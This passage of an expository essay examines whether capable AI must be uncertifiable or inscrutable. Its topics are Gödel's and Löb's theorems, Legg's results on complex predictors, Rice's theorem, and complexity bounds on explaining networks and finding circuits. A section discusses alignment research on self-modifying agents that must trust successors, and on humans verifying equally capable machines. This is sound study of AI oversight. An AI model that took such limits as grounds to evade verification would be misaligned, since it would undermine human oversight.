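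His derivation assumes that she proves only truths, an assumption that his own appendix shows can lead to a paradox. In the 1980s, William Reinhardt re-derived the result that a knower cannot know which machine it is, using a formal theory of knowledge that avoids this paradox. In 2000, Timothy Carlson proved that a knower can consistently know that it is some machine.

Gödel had reached a similar position in his Gibbs Lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole numbers that no human could ever solve. If a machine could produce exactly the mathematics that people can prove, its consistency would be such a problem, because it would be true but people could not prove it. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines, but he did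 not claim to have proved it.

Gödel also considered what would follow if the human mind does not surpass every finite machine. A finite rule might then produce all the axioms that people find evident. People could see that the axioms were true one at a time, but could never know with mathematical certainty that all of them were. They could only infer it from enough instances, as they do with facts of nature. Hao Wang reported in *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974) that Gödel told him a machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience. But nobody could prove that it was equivalent, or even that it would produce only correct theorems about whole numbers.

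This argument comes closer than any other from Gödel's theorems to the claim that people can find a machine as capable as themselves but cannot certify it, but it doesn't show that the machine would be incomprehensible. Nearly all ordinary mathematics fits into Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, whose axioms take up about a page. A student can learn why each axiom is there and write a short program that lists everything that follows from them. She can explain how the program works and why each theorem it prints is a theorem. But if the theory is consistent, no proof within it can show that the program will never print a contradiction. Mathematicians rely on the theory because its axioms seem true of sets and a century of use has turned up no contradiction.

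The obstacle would be the same even if the program that matched human mathematics were ten lines long. Benacerraf suggests that his own program may be too complex for him to ascertain, but his argument does not require this. (Legg also applied incompleteness to machines, but his theorem is about predictors and does involve their complexity.) In a footnote to the Gibbs Lecture, Gödel imagined that physiologists might one day know with empirical certainty that the brain is a machine, and exactly how the part that does mathematics works. People would then understand the machine in detail but still have no proof that it was sound.

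The limit on what people can prove is also quite specific. If the student's program discards any theorem longer than a thousand symbols, people can easily prove that it will never print one. A proof that a machine stays within some limit need not show that all its reasoning is correct. People can also prove that a machine weaker than themselves is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a principle that Peano arithmetic cannot prove.

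### Too simple to understand itself

According to a popular saying, if the human brain were simple enough for people to understand, they would be too simple to understand it. George Pugh attributed the saying in 1977 to his father, the physicist Emerson Pugh. One reason to believe it is that a full description of a system seems too big to fit inside the system. The description would have to cover the part of the system that holds it, so it would have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever.

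A program of two lines shows that this can't be right. In Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

When run, the program prints exactly these two lines. The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap (`%r`) where the template itself belongs. The second line fills the gap with the template and prints the result. The program avoids the regress by using one piece of text twice, as the template and as the text that fills its gap. Gödel used a similar substitution to make G refer to itself. Living cells and von Neumann's self-reproducing machine also use a description twice. A cell follows the instructions in its DNA to build proteins, and copies the same DNA for its offspring.

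Stephen Kleene had proved the general result in 1938. His recursion theorem implies that if a program can do something with another program's text, some program can do the same with its own text. A program can count its own lines, look for errors in itself, or run a copy of itself, all without reading its text from a file. Nothing in logic therefore prevents a system from containing a complete and exact description of its own design.

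A system can contain a description of itself without understanding it. Nearly every human cell has a copy of the genome but doesn't understand it, and the two-line program doesn't understand Python. A full description of itself also isn't enough to let a system predict its own behavior. For example, a program written to predict its own answer to a yes-or-no question and then give the opposite answer will always predict wrongly.

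Unlike a short program with plenty of spare memory, a brain cannot store a full list of its own connections, which is also far too long for the genome. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from measurements of rat brains, that one connection can store about 4.7 bits. Listing the connections takes about 37 bits each, roughly eight times as much, so no one could memorise their own wiring. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) similarly argue in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about cannot represent every detail of that world, because its model has to fit inside it.

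The saying is therefore right about memorising every detail, but understanding rarely requires that. The recursion theorem doesn't show whether a good enough simplification of the brain exists, because that depends on how the brain works.

### Trusting an equal

The limit on self-certification becomes a practical problem for an AI that improves itself. In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped that such a system would prove that each change to its own code was safe before making it. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this hard.

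To show that its own proofs are reliable, a formal system would have to prove "if X is provable in the system, then X is true" for every statement X. By Löb's theorem, a system with enough arithmetic can prove this for a given X only if it can prove X itself. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which X is 0 = 1. "If 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that the system is consistent, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1.

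The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then X". Assume that the system has proved "if X is provable, then X". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then X" is provable, because it is equivalent to L.
2. The system can check proofs, so "L is provable" is provable too. Together these make X provable.
3. By the assumption, X is then true. So if L is provable, X is true.
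4. But that is L, so the system has now proved L. L is therefore provable, and by step 3, X is true.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-improving machines in a 2013 paper, which the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced. They wanted agents that would approve building similar agents with the same goals, generation after generation, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose that a parent agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule in T. To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, the parent must prove in T, for every action the successor might choose, that if T proves the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that it already proves safe.

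The parent builds a successor largely to find actions the parent has not thought of, so it cannot examine every action in advance. Like Yudkowsky watching Kasparov play chess, it cannot predict the moves but needs assurance about the result.

The parent can trust a weaker successor. If its own system is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only something weaker still. A parent that starts with a hundred such axioms, each stating that everything the previous system proves is true, can have a hundred generations of successors, but each reasons with a weaker system than the last, whereas a self-improving machine is meant to get stronger. The difficulty doesn't come from opacity, because the agents in the 2013 paper are completely specified, with nothing learned or hidden.

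One remedy is to restrict what the successor can do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests making it a theorem-proving assistant that never acts. The parent can then check each proof itself instead of having to trust the successor's reasoning in general. For a machine that rewrites itself, the paper suggests limiting which parts of its code it may change. Both restrictions prevent the successor from doing some of what it was meant to do.

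Another approach is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Löb's theorem needs only three assumptions about an agent: it believes whatever the logic proves, it draws simple inferences from its beliefs, and when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. These assumptions look harmless, and much of game theory and computer science relies on them. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

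An agent that uses probabilities may not need proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, and the procedure in *Logical Induction* provably has a kind of trust in its own later probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Armstrong's observation with agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. The paper proves that one version, which chooses its responses to all possible situations at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the results depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, so no earlier agent has to trust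 a later one.

A more realistic agent chooses its response to one situation at a time, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the paper, the agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability p to pressing green the other time, it expects 10p dollars from green and 5(1 − p) from red, so it presses red whenever p is below one third. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues can prove that it won't want to only by assuming that such failures never arise, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. They describe all their results as sketches.

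They hope that this kind of theorem will eventually also cover people deciding whether to trust an AI. A person facing a machine that reasons as well as they do is in much the same position as the parent agent. The person may have good evidence that the machine's conclusions are usually right, but cannot prove with their own reasoning alone that they always will be.

Equally capable systems can still prove particular things about each other. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses programs that can read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One program, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum length is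 large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Their code guarantees that if there is a short enough proof that they both cooperate, they do. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, due to Andrew Critch, then shows that such a proof exists. Both programs find it, although neither can prove that the other's reasoning is sound in general.

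## Legg's proof that powerful predictors are complex and cannot be certified

Gödel's theorems can apply even to a very short program, such as the one that lists the theorems of set theory, but for machines that learn, complexity and unprovability seem to go together. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, argued that powerful prediction algorithms exist, that they are all highly complex, and that beyond a moderate level of complexity we cannot find them mathematically. He took this as a limit on the use of mathematics for intelligent systems in general. The paper's theorems have short proofs, and they support much less than the claim that a capable AI must be inscrutable, which others have since cited the paper as proving.

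### What counts as learning a sequence

Legg considers infinite sequences of zeros and ones that some program can generate. A predictor is a program that reads the start of a sequence and guesses the next symbol. It must answer for every possible start, but it can use unlimited time and memory.

A predictor "learns to predict" a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. From some point on, every guess is right, though nobody has to know when that point comes. A predictor that makes a trillion mistakes and then no more has learned the sequence, but one that is wrong at every millionth symbol never learns it.

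Solomonoff's predictor, which mixes the predictions of every program, learns all these sequences, but no computer can run it. Legg asked how close a predictor that a computer can run could come to matching it. He measured each sequence by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. He defined P(n) as the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity n or less. For example, a predictor in P(1,000) learns every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate.

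Any one sequence that a program can generate is easy to predict. A slightly longer program can count the symbols so far, generate one more than that, and output the last. A predictor can also be far simpler than a sequence it learns. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros. If the sequence begins with a million coin tosses, its complexity is about a million bits, but the predictor needs only a few. The difficulty is learning many different sequences with the same program.

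### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

Putnam's argument that every predictor a computer can run will miss some pattern reappears in Legg's Lemma 3.3. It gives a recipe for a sequence that a given predictor gets wrong at every step, which is to run the predictor and write down the opposite of each guess. Suppose the predictor guesses that the last symbol will repeat, and guesses 0 at the start:

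| Seen so far | Guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence. A programmer could repair the predictor by having it guess that each symbol will match the one two places earlier, and guess 0 for the first two symbols. The new predictor makes only one mistake on 101010…, but the recipe now produces 11001100…, and the new predictor gets every symbol wrong.

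A predictor that gives probabilities instead of definite guesses does no better than a coin flip against the same recipe. Legg notes that the statistician Philip Dawid made the related point in 1985 that, for any statistical forecasting system, there are sequences on which its probabilities don't match how often the predicted events happen.

The program that generates the defeating sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions that run it and flip its answer. The sequence's complexity therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most a small constant, c, which is the same for every predictor.

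Putnam made his argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions Putnam thought such a formula should meet. It should eventually detect any computable pattern, so that the probability it gives to the pattern continuing rises above one half and stays there. It should also be computable. Putnam's construction shows that no formula meets both. In a radio talk, he described the result as an argument against the possibility of a "cleverest possible" learning machine.

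Carnap replied that a formula need not detect every pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a law that the prime-numbered positions in a sequence are red, and Carnap said no physicist would seriously consider it. He was content with laws in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. A program can learn every law of that kind. Putnam held that scientists' existing methods could establish the prime-number law, so a formula meant to capture those methods should detect it too.

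Putnam also thought that scientists already had a method that met both conditions. They propose hypotheses over time, and predict with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. They will eventually adopt the true hypothesis and keep it, but only if someone proposes it. If a program does the proposing, the recipe defeats the program and the method together. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's method and Carnap's are in the same position.

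There is no particular reason to expect nature to produce the sequence that defeats a given predictor, but an opponent might. If one player has to guess whether the other will show heads or tails, and the other can run a copy of the guesser's program, the other can win every time by showing the opposite of its guess.

### The price of generality

Putnam's argument shows that every predictor misses something. Legg worked out how complex a predictor must be to miss nothing below a given level. Suppose that a predictor p belongs to P(n):

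1. Some sequence defeats p at every step, so p does not learn it.
2. Since p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, the defeating sequence has a complexity above n.
3. The complexity of the defeating sequence is at most the complexity of p plus c.
4. The complexity of p is therefore greater than n − c.

This is his Theorem 4.3. If c were 100 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits would have a complexity above 9,900 bits.

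Legg also showed that predictors only slightly more complex than this exist. His construction uses a number h, which is how many programs of up to n bits go on printing for ever. The predictor has h built into it. After seeing k symbols, it does the following:

1. It runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have each printed k + 1 symbols.
2. It looks among these outputs for one whose first k symbols match the sequence so far.
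3. It guesses the next symbol of that output.

Once k is large enough, every program that eventually stops printing has dropped out, leaving only the h endless sequences. Since there are finitely many, a long enough start tells them apart, and from then on the guesses are right. The number h is below 2ⁿ⁺¹, so writing it down takes at most n + 1 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. When n is 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

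Nearly all of this predictor's complexity is in h. Anyone who has followed the three steps can describe the program, explain its guesses, prove that it works if h is correct, and write it again for a different n. They lack only the value of h. No program can calculate h from n, because a short program that did so could replace the stored number and make the predictor simpler than Theorem 4.3 allows.

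This predictor is highly complex in Legg's sense, yet its workings are easy to follow. *Complexity and Intelligence* distinguishes this sense of "complex" from the everyday one, which suggests a huge machine with incomprehensibly many gears. Theorem 4.3 is about the length of programs, and it would take a further argument to show that nobody can understand how they work.

### Why no proof can certify them

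Legg's Theorem 7.1 is about proofs that a particular program belongs to P(n). The argument starts with a consistent formal system that can express such statements and a search program that goes through all the system's proofs one by one. When the search finds a proof that some program belongs to P(n), it prints that program and stops.

The search program contains the axioms, the code for checking proofs, and the number n. Only n varies, and it takes few bits to write down, about ten for a thousand and twenty for a million, plus a few to mark the end. Suppose the search prints a program p. Then the search program is itself a short description of p, so p's complexity is at most a constant plus roughly log₂ n. But every member of P(n) has a complexity above n − c. Once n is large enough, p is too simple to belong to P(n), even though the system has proved that it does.

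If the system is strong enough to derive Theorem 4.3, it can also prove that p is too simple to belong to P(n), and so contradicts itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that any particular program belongs to P(n) once n passes some threshold, although infinitely many programs do. Legg modelled the proof on Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's theorem. Legg's argument resembles the paradox of "the smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words", a phrase that itself describes the number in under twenty words.

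The threshold depends on the formal system and the programming language. Legg puts it "in the order of 1000" for reasonable choices, but does not derive the figure. The proof works only if n − c exceeds the length of the search program. For example, if c and the fixed part of the search program totaled 980 bits, the threshold would be just under 1,000, since writing down n takes about another 18 bits. So his estimate requires the axioms and a proof checker to fit into several hundred bits of a very compact language. They would take more in an ordinary language, where a 2,000-character version would be 16,000 bits long.

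Either threshold is tiny compared with Olmo 3's weights file, which contains about 500 billion bits. A thousand bits is only 125 characters, or about two lines of text, so predictors just beyond either threshold could be shorter than most programs that people write and maintain. People could read these predictors but not certify them, because nobody can establish that the number inside is the right one.

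Adding axioms raises the threshold. If someone knew the value of h for n = 5,000, they could add it as an axiom, and the enlarged system could prove that the predictor with this h belongs to P(5,000). But the new axiom would make the system's description about 5,000 bits longer. In general, a formal system can prove that a predictor belongs to P(n) only if n is not much greater than the length of the system's axioms in bits.

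### Sequences that nobody can compute

Legg next proved that for any n, there is a sequence that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn, although the sequence's complexity is only slightly above n.

A small version of the proof uses three predictors. A fourth program copies the prediction of whichever of the three has made the fewest mistakes so far. The recipe for defeating predictors gives a sequence on which this fourth program is always wrong, so the predictor it copies makes another mistake at every step. After 300 steps, each of the three has made at least 100 mistakes, and all three keep making mistakes forever. The full proof does the same with all predictors shorter than n bits.

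A predictor for such a sequence needs what Legg calls "special information which cannot be learnt just through observing the sequence". His Lemma 6.2 shows how unusual these sequences are. Suppose that some program prints the nth symbol of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, at least from some point on. Then a single short predictor learns the sequence, however complex it is. After n symbols, this predictor does the following:

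1. It runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
2. It keeps those whose output matches the n symbols so far and includes at least one more.
3. It copies the next symbol from the first program on the list.

When n is large enough, it always keeps the right program. Only finitely many programs come earlier on the list, and each can cause at most one further mistake, because a program that has predicted wrongly never matches again.

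The limit of 2ⁿ steps allows 2¹⁰⁰ steps for the hundredth symbol, which would take some 40,000 years on a computer that does 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the fastest supercomputers. The lemma excludes a sequence only if every program that generates it exceeds the limit again and again. Legg says the lemma also holds for limits that grow much faster, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. He describes the sequences that require a complex predictor as practically impossible to compute.

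One short predictor is therefore enough for every sequence that anyone could generate at any length, and the proof that it works takes half a page. In that sense, an elegant and very general theory of prediction does exist. But the predictor is too slow to be practical. After 40 symbols, it must run about 2⁴¹ programs for 2⁴¹ steps each, which would take the same supercomputer 56 days. After 100 symbols, a single guess would take about 2 × 10³⁵ years.

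Legg points out that versions of his theorem hold for measures of complexity that count computing time, because flipping one bit takes almost no time. Under such a measure, a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself. This fits the slow predictor, which is easy to understand but takes a lot of computing time to run.

A cipher illustrates the practical problem better than the uncomputably hard sequences do. The standard cipher AES can turn a 128-bit key into a long stream of bits that looks random. The method is public, short and fast, and students learn how each step works. The slow predictor would eventually learn the stream. But nobody knows how to predict it from a realistic amount of data much faster than by trying keys, and trying all 2¹²⁸ of them at 10¹⁸ a second would take about ten trillion years. A person who has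 the key can predict every bit, so one missing number is all that prevents someone who understands the method from predicting its output, as is also the case with h.

Legg recognised that his assumptions were too loose to capture this. He observed that restricting only the programs that generate the sequences makes the problem trivial, because the slow predictor can then learn them all. He suggested also restricting the predictors and asking how quickly they learn, which he expected to be much harder to analyse.

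### Would experiment do better?

Legg concluded from his theorems that at some point the development of very general predictors "must become mainly an experimental endeavour". This forecast has held up well. Researchers who train neural networks, including those at DeepMind, the AI company Legg co-founded four years later, mostly find out what works by trying it.

But the theorems don't explain why. Experiments couldn't establish that a program belongs to P(n) either, because membership depends on its long-run performance on sequences that include some nobody can generate, and a program that has been right a billion times in a row may still go wrong later. Experiments can show that a predictor does well on the data people have, and Theorem 7.1 doesn't rule out using mathematics to help show this. Legg's less formal reason, that complicated algorithms are hard to analyse even where no theorem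 rules it out, is more persuasive.

Mathematicians can also prove guarantees about very large classes of sequences if they choose the classes well. Lemma 6.2 is one example, and *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives others for learners that start with a list of hypotheses and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule. If the true process is on the list with a prior probability of w, a learner that averages over all the hypotheses has a total expected error of at most ln(1/w) over an infinite sequence, by a standard measure of the distance between probabilities. When w is one in a thousand, this bound is about 7. A learner that always uses the single most probable hypothesis has a proven bound of 21/w, or 21,000 for the same w. Its actual error is often much smaller, but the comparison still gives engineers a reason to prefer averaging.

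These guarantees hold only if the true process is on the list. Legg and colleagues remark that Sherlock Holmes always has this advantage, since one of the people involved must be guilty. They warn that Bayesian learning can fail dramatically without it. The obvious remedy is to list all computable hypotheses, but the rest of their 2008 paper uses Legg's theorems to argue that there is "no hope" for a practical algorithm that can learn any computable data. They repeat the estimate of 1,000 and the remark about experiment but leave out the lemma on computing time, so readers don't learn that nobody could generate the sequences behind the theorems in practice.

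Some guarantees hold for any sequence. Sterkenburg describes a method that combines a pool of predictors and gives more weight to those that have done well. The loss on each forecast is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the symbol that came next, so a forecast of one half has a loss of one bit. If the pool has a thousand predictors that start with equal weight, the combination's total loss never exceeds that of the best predictor by more than about ten bits, however long the sequence is.

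Putnam's argument applies again when the pool contains every computable predictor, since no computer can run that combination. Solomonoff's approach tries to avoid this by accepting a predictor that computers can only approximate. Sterkenburg argues in his March 2026 chapter that this doesn't work, because anyone who uses the approximations must decide at each step when to stop calculating and predict. If a program makes that decision, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, which fails on some sequence. If no program can make it, people still have no usable method.

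Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method people can run, including deep neural networks, depends on restrictive assumptions that suit some data and not others. He discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who found that networks with randomly chosen weights tend to compute functions with short descriptions. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Sterkenburg thinks the finding may be important, but as a first step towards identifying what these networks assume. He would rather researchers asked which kinds of data those assumptions suit than whether the networks approach a universal ideal. The first question is much more manageable than whether a predictor belongs to P(n), and people can investigate it by both proof and experiment.

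### A trained model as the complex predictor

In 2025, participants in an online debate about whether AI had to be inscrutable used Legg's paper to explain why trained models are so hard to read. One took it to prove that a learner must be as complex as the complex sequences it predicts, and inferred that the learned parts of AI systems will get harder to interpret as the systems improve. Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay on glass boxes also cited the theorem as a reason to expect intelligent algorithms to become opaque. On this reading, a trained model with billions of weights is the kind of complex predictor that Legg proved necessary.

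The claim about complex sequences is false if taken literally, because a predictor that always guesses 0 learns some sequences of any given complexity. Theorem 4.3 is about predictors that learn every sequence up to a given complexity, and language models are not among them. For example, one line of code can generate the sequence that has a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and a 0 everywhere else. A trained model cannot learn this sequence if its input is a fixed number of recent symbols and it has no other memory. The gaps between the 1s eventually become longer than the input. From then on, the input is all zeros just before each 1, and also at many points where another 0 follows. The model makes the same prediction in both cases, so it is wrong infinitely often.

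A model with a trillion weights is therefore outside P(n) even for small n, and so is every machine with a fixed amount of memory. This hardly matters to the people who use such machines. Legg extends his results to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. But these results are also about agents that succeed in the limit across a whole class of computable problems. Humans are general intelligences, yet a person without pen and paper would fail this standard too, because they would soon lose count of the zeros.

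The debate and the theorem also refer to the complexity of different things. The theorem measures the complexity of the predictor program before it sees the sequence. Suppose a 200-line program trains a new network on all the symbols so far whenever it has to make a guess. The network may have billions of weights, but the program learns them from the sequence, so they don't count towards its complexity. At 40 characters a line, the program is about 64,000 bits long. By Theorem 4.3, it cannot belong to P(n) for any n much above 64,000, however large the network grows.

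A model trained beforehand on other data is different, because its weights are part of the predictor from the start and can make it very complex. But more training doesn't supply the missing information. If a short program produced the training data, the finished weights are only slightly more complex than that program and the training code together. Real-world data contain a great deal of information, but facts about tyres and horses don't reveal h. For n = 1,000, a random guess at h has about one chance in 10³⁰¹ of being right.

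The limits therefore apply equally to learned and designed predictors. They would also apply to people, if a computer could in principle simulate a brain. So they are not evidence that search can produce a general intelligence where design cannot.

A weaker version of the claim made in the debate is true. A system that knows more will usually be larger, because a billion unrelated facts take room to store. Counting the possible combinations of facts shows this without Legg's theorems. How hard such a system is to interpret depends on how it stores the facts, and people could read Cyc's one at a time.

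## What cannot be decided or computed about a program

Legg's theorem is about one demanding property, learning every sequence up to some complexity. A theorem in Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral thesis covers almost any question about what a program does. Rice proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can tell for every program whether it ever answers "yes". The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "yes", which anyone can settle by searching the text.

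The proof starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a program eventually stops or runs forever. No program can test this correctly for every program, because someone could write a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it ever answers "yes". To find out whether a program A stops, we could write a program B that runs A, ignores A's output, and then answers "yes". B answers "yes" exactly when A stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same method works for other properties if B runs A and then imitates a program that has the property. This requires that a program that runs forever without printing anything lacks the property. If it has the property, the argument works for the opposite property instead.

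### One program at a time

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides, for every program, whether the program has a given nontrivial behavior. People who cite the theorem against understanding AI tend to leave out "for every program", but the proof depends on it, because the program it uses could be any program at all. We can see that `print("yes")` outputs "yes" without a general procedure, and the theorem doesn't rule out a checker that may sometimes return "I can't tell".

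Linux relies on such a checker. It lets users load small programs into the kernel, but first a verifier works through the paths each program could take, and it refuses any program that it cannot show to be safe and certain to finish. It turns away some harmless programs, and their authors have to rewrite them in a form the verifier can follow. A programming language can do similar work in advance. If every loop must state how many times it will repeat before it starts, every program in the language stops, and the halting problem disappears for that language. (Some other questions remain undecidable even there, such as whether two programs always give the same output.)

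Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a single pass through a neural network either. The pass performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always ends. If the input has a fixed size, there are finitely many inputs, and a computer could settle any question about the network's answers by trying every input. But a network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, about 10²³⁶. The obstacle is then the amount of computation needed, which is the subject of computational complexity theory.

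### What it costs to explain a verdict

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues asked whether neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models in this sense. The models they studied take a list of yes-or-no features and return a yes-or-no answer, as a program that approves or rejects loans might. One of the simpler models is the perceptron, which adds up the weights of the features that are present and accepts if the total reaches a threshold.

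For example, a perceptron might give an applicant 3 points for a steady job, 2 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and require 4 points for acceptance. An applicant with everything except savings scores 6. Losing the job would lower the score to 3 and reverse the decision. The job and the home together guarantee acceptance because they give 5 points, but no single feature is enough. A program can find the fewest changes that would reverse a decision, and the fewest features that guarantee it, by ranking the features by how much each one helps. In a neural network with several layers, a job might count only for applicants without savings, so there is no fixed ranking.

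Barceló and colleagues worked out how hard four such questions are for each type of model. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| Question | Decision trees | Perceptrons | Layered networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse the verdict? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Does this set of features guarantee the verdict? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
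| Do some k features or fewer guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing features lead to acceptance? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If someone proposes which features to change, running the network once is enough to check the answer. For a coNP-complete problem, a refutation is easy to check. One counterexample disproves a claimed guarantee, but confirming the guarantee may mean trying every combination of the other features, and 60 features have about 10¹⁸ combinations. Finding the smallest guarantee means searching through many sets of features, each of which is hard to check. That puts the problem in the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists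 believe to be harder still. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether any exist.

The table supports the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain, but the difficulty also depends on the question asked. Finding the smallest guarantee is hard even for decision trees, a standard example of a readable model. Exact counting is as hard for perceptrons as for layered networks, although good estimates can be computed quickly only for perceptrons. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and they studied only explanations of single verdicts, which can leave a model's general strategy unexplained.

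These are also worst-case results. The proofs use the fact that networks can imitate logic circuits. A neuron that outputs the larger of 0 and 1 − x acts as a NOT gate, and one that outputs the larger of 0 and x + y − 1 acts as an AND gate. Some networks therefore encode very hard logic problems, and any method that explains every network quickly would have to solve them. Nothing shows that training produces such networks. The general logic problem is NP-complete, but engineers regularly solve instances with millions of variables because those instances have structure that makes them easier. Trained networks might have such structure too, but the theorems can't show whether they do.

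Later work has tested some ways around these results. *Hard to Explain* (2024) finds that requiring explanations to hold only for realistic inputs can make them harder to find, because if a neural network is used to decide which inputs are realistic, the difficulty of analysing that network carries over to the whole problem. Another approach is to use a more restricted model, such as a neural additive model, which gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results. This makes small guarantees easier to find, but *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that once a small fixed number of features can interact, finding the smallest guarantee is as hard as for general neural networks.

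### Looking for circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually want to know which neurons produce a network's output, and less often which features of the input mattered. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how hard it is to find these neurons. A circuit is a set of connected neurons within a network. The basic question is whether some circuit of at most u neurons gives the same answer as the whole network on a particular input when all the other neurons are switched off.

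Finding the smallest circuit within a neural network that reproduces the network's behavior on particular inputs is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. In a network of 300 neurons, there are about 7.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 of them. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem stays hard even when the network is shallow, and that several kinds of approximate answer are also intractable to compute. The problem is harder still if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap in difficulty explains why a circuit can look right on the inputs researchers test and still fail on others.

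They also found problems that can be solved quickly. One is to find a working circuit that contains at least one neuron it needs, although its other neurons may be superfluous. A program can switch neurons off in a fixed order. The network works with every neuron on and fails with every neuron off, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks it. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The resulting circuit may be nearly as large as the network, but it gives researchers a place to intervene with a predictable effect.

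Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about which networks are easy to analyse. They add that existing search methods often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are a reason for caution, but they don't prove the problem is hard, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem, as the methods of neuroscience did on the 6502 chip. Researchers do find useful circuits in practice, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), most of the methods explain only the choice of a single token, and it is hard to tell whether a circuit is the only mechanism at work.

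### Building things that can be checked

In the 2025 debate about inscrutable AI, one participant argued that people in any field make a complex artefact secure by restricting how they build it, not by trying to secure it afterwards. He wrote that a program written in a suitable language with proof in mind may be easy to verify, but that every attempt to verify an arbitrary file from the internet may fail. He doubted that anyone could prove that 175 billion numbers produced by training are safe.

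His example was the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has proved this, so nobody can prove that a program which repeats the rule until it reaches 1 will always stop. He advised building programs with methods that never produce such problems. Other participants objected that much is known about the rule. Computers have confirmed that it reaches 1 from every number up to 2⁷¹, so the program is known to stop if it accepts only starting values below 2⁶⁴.

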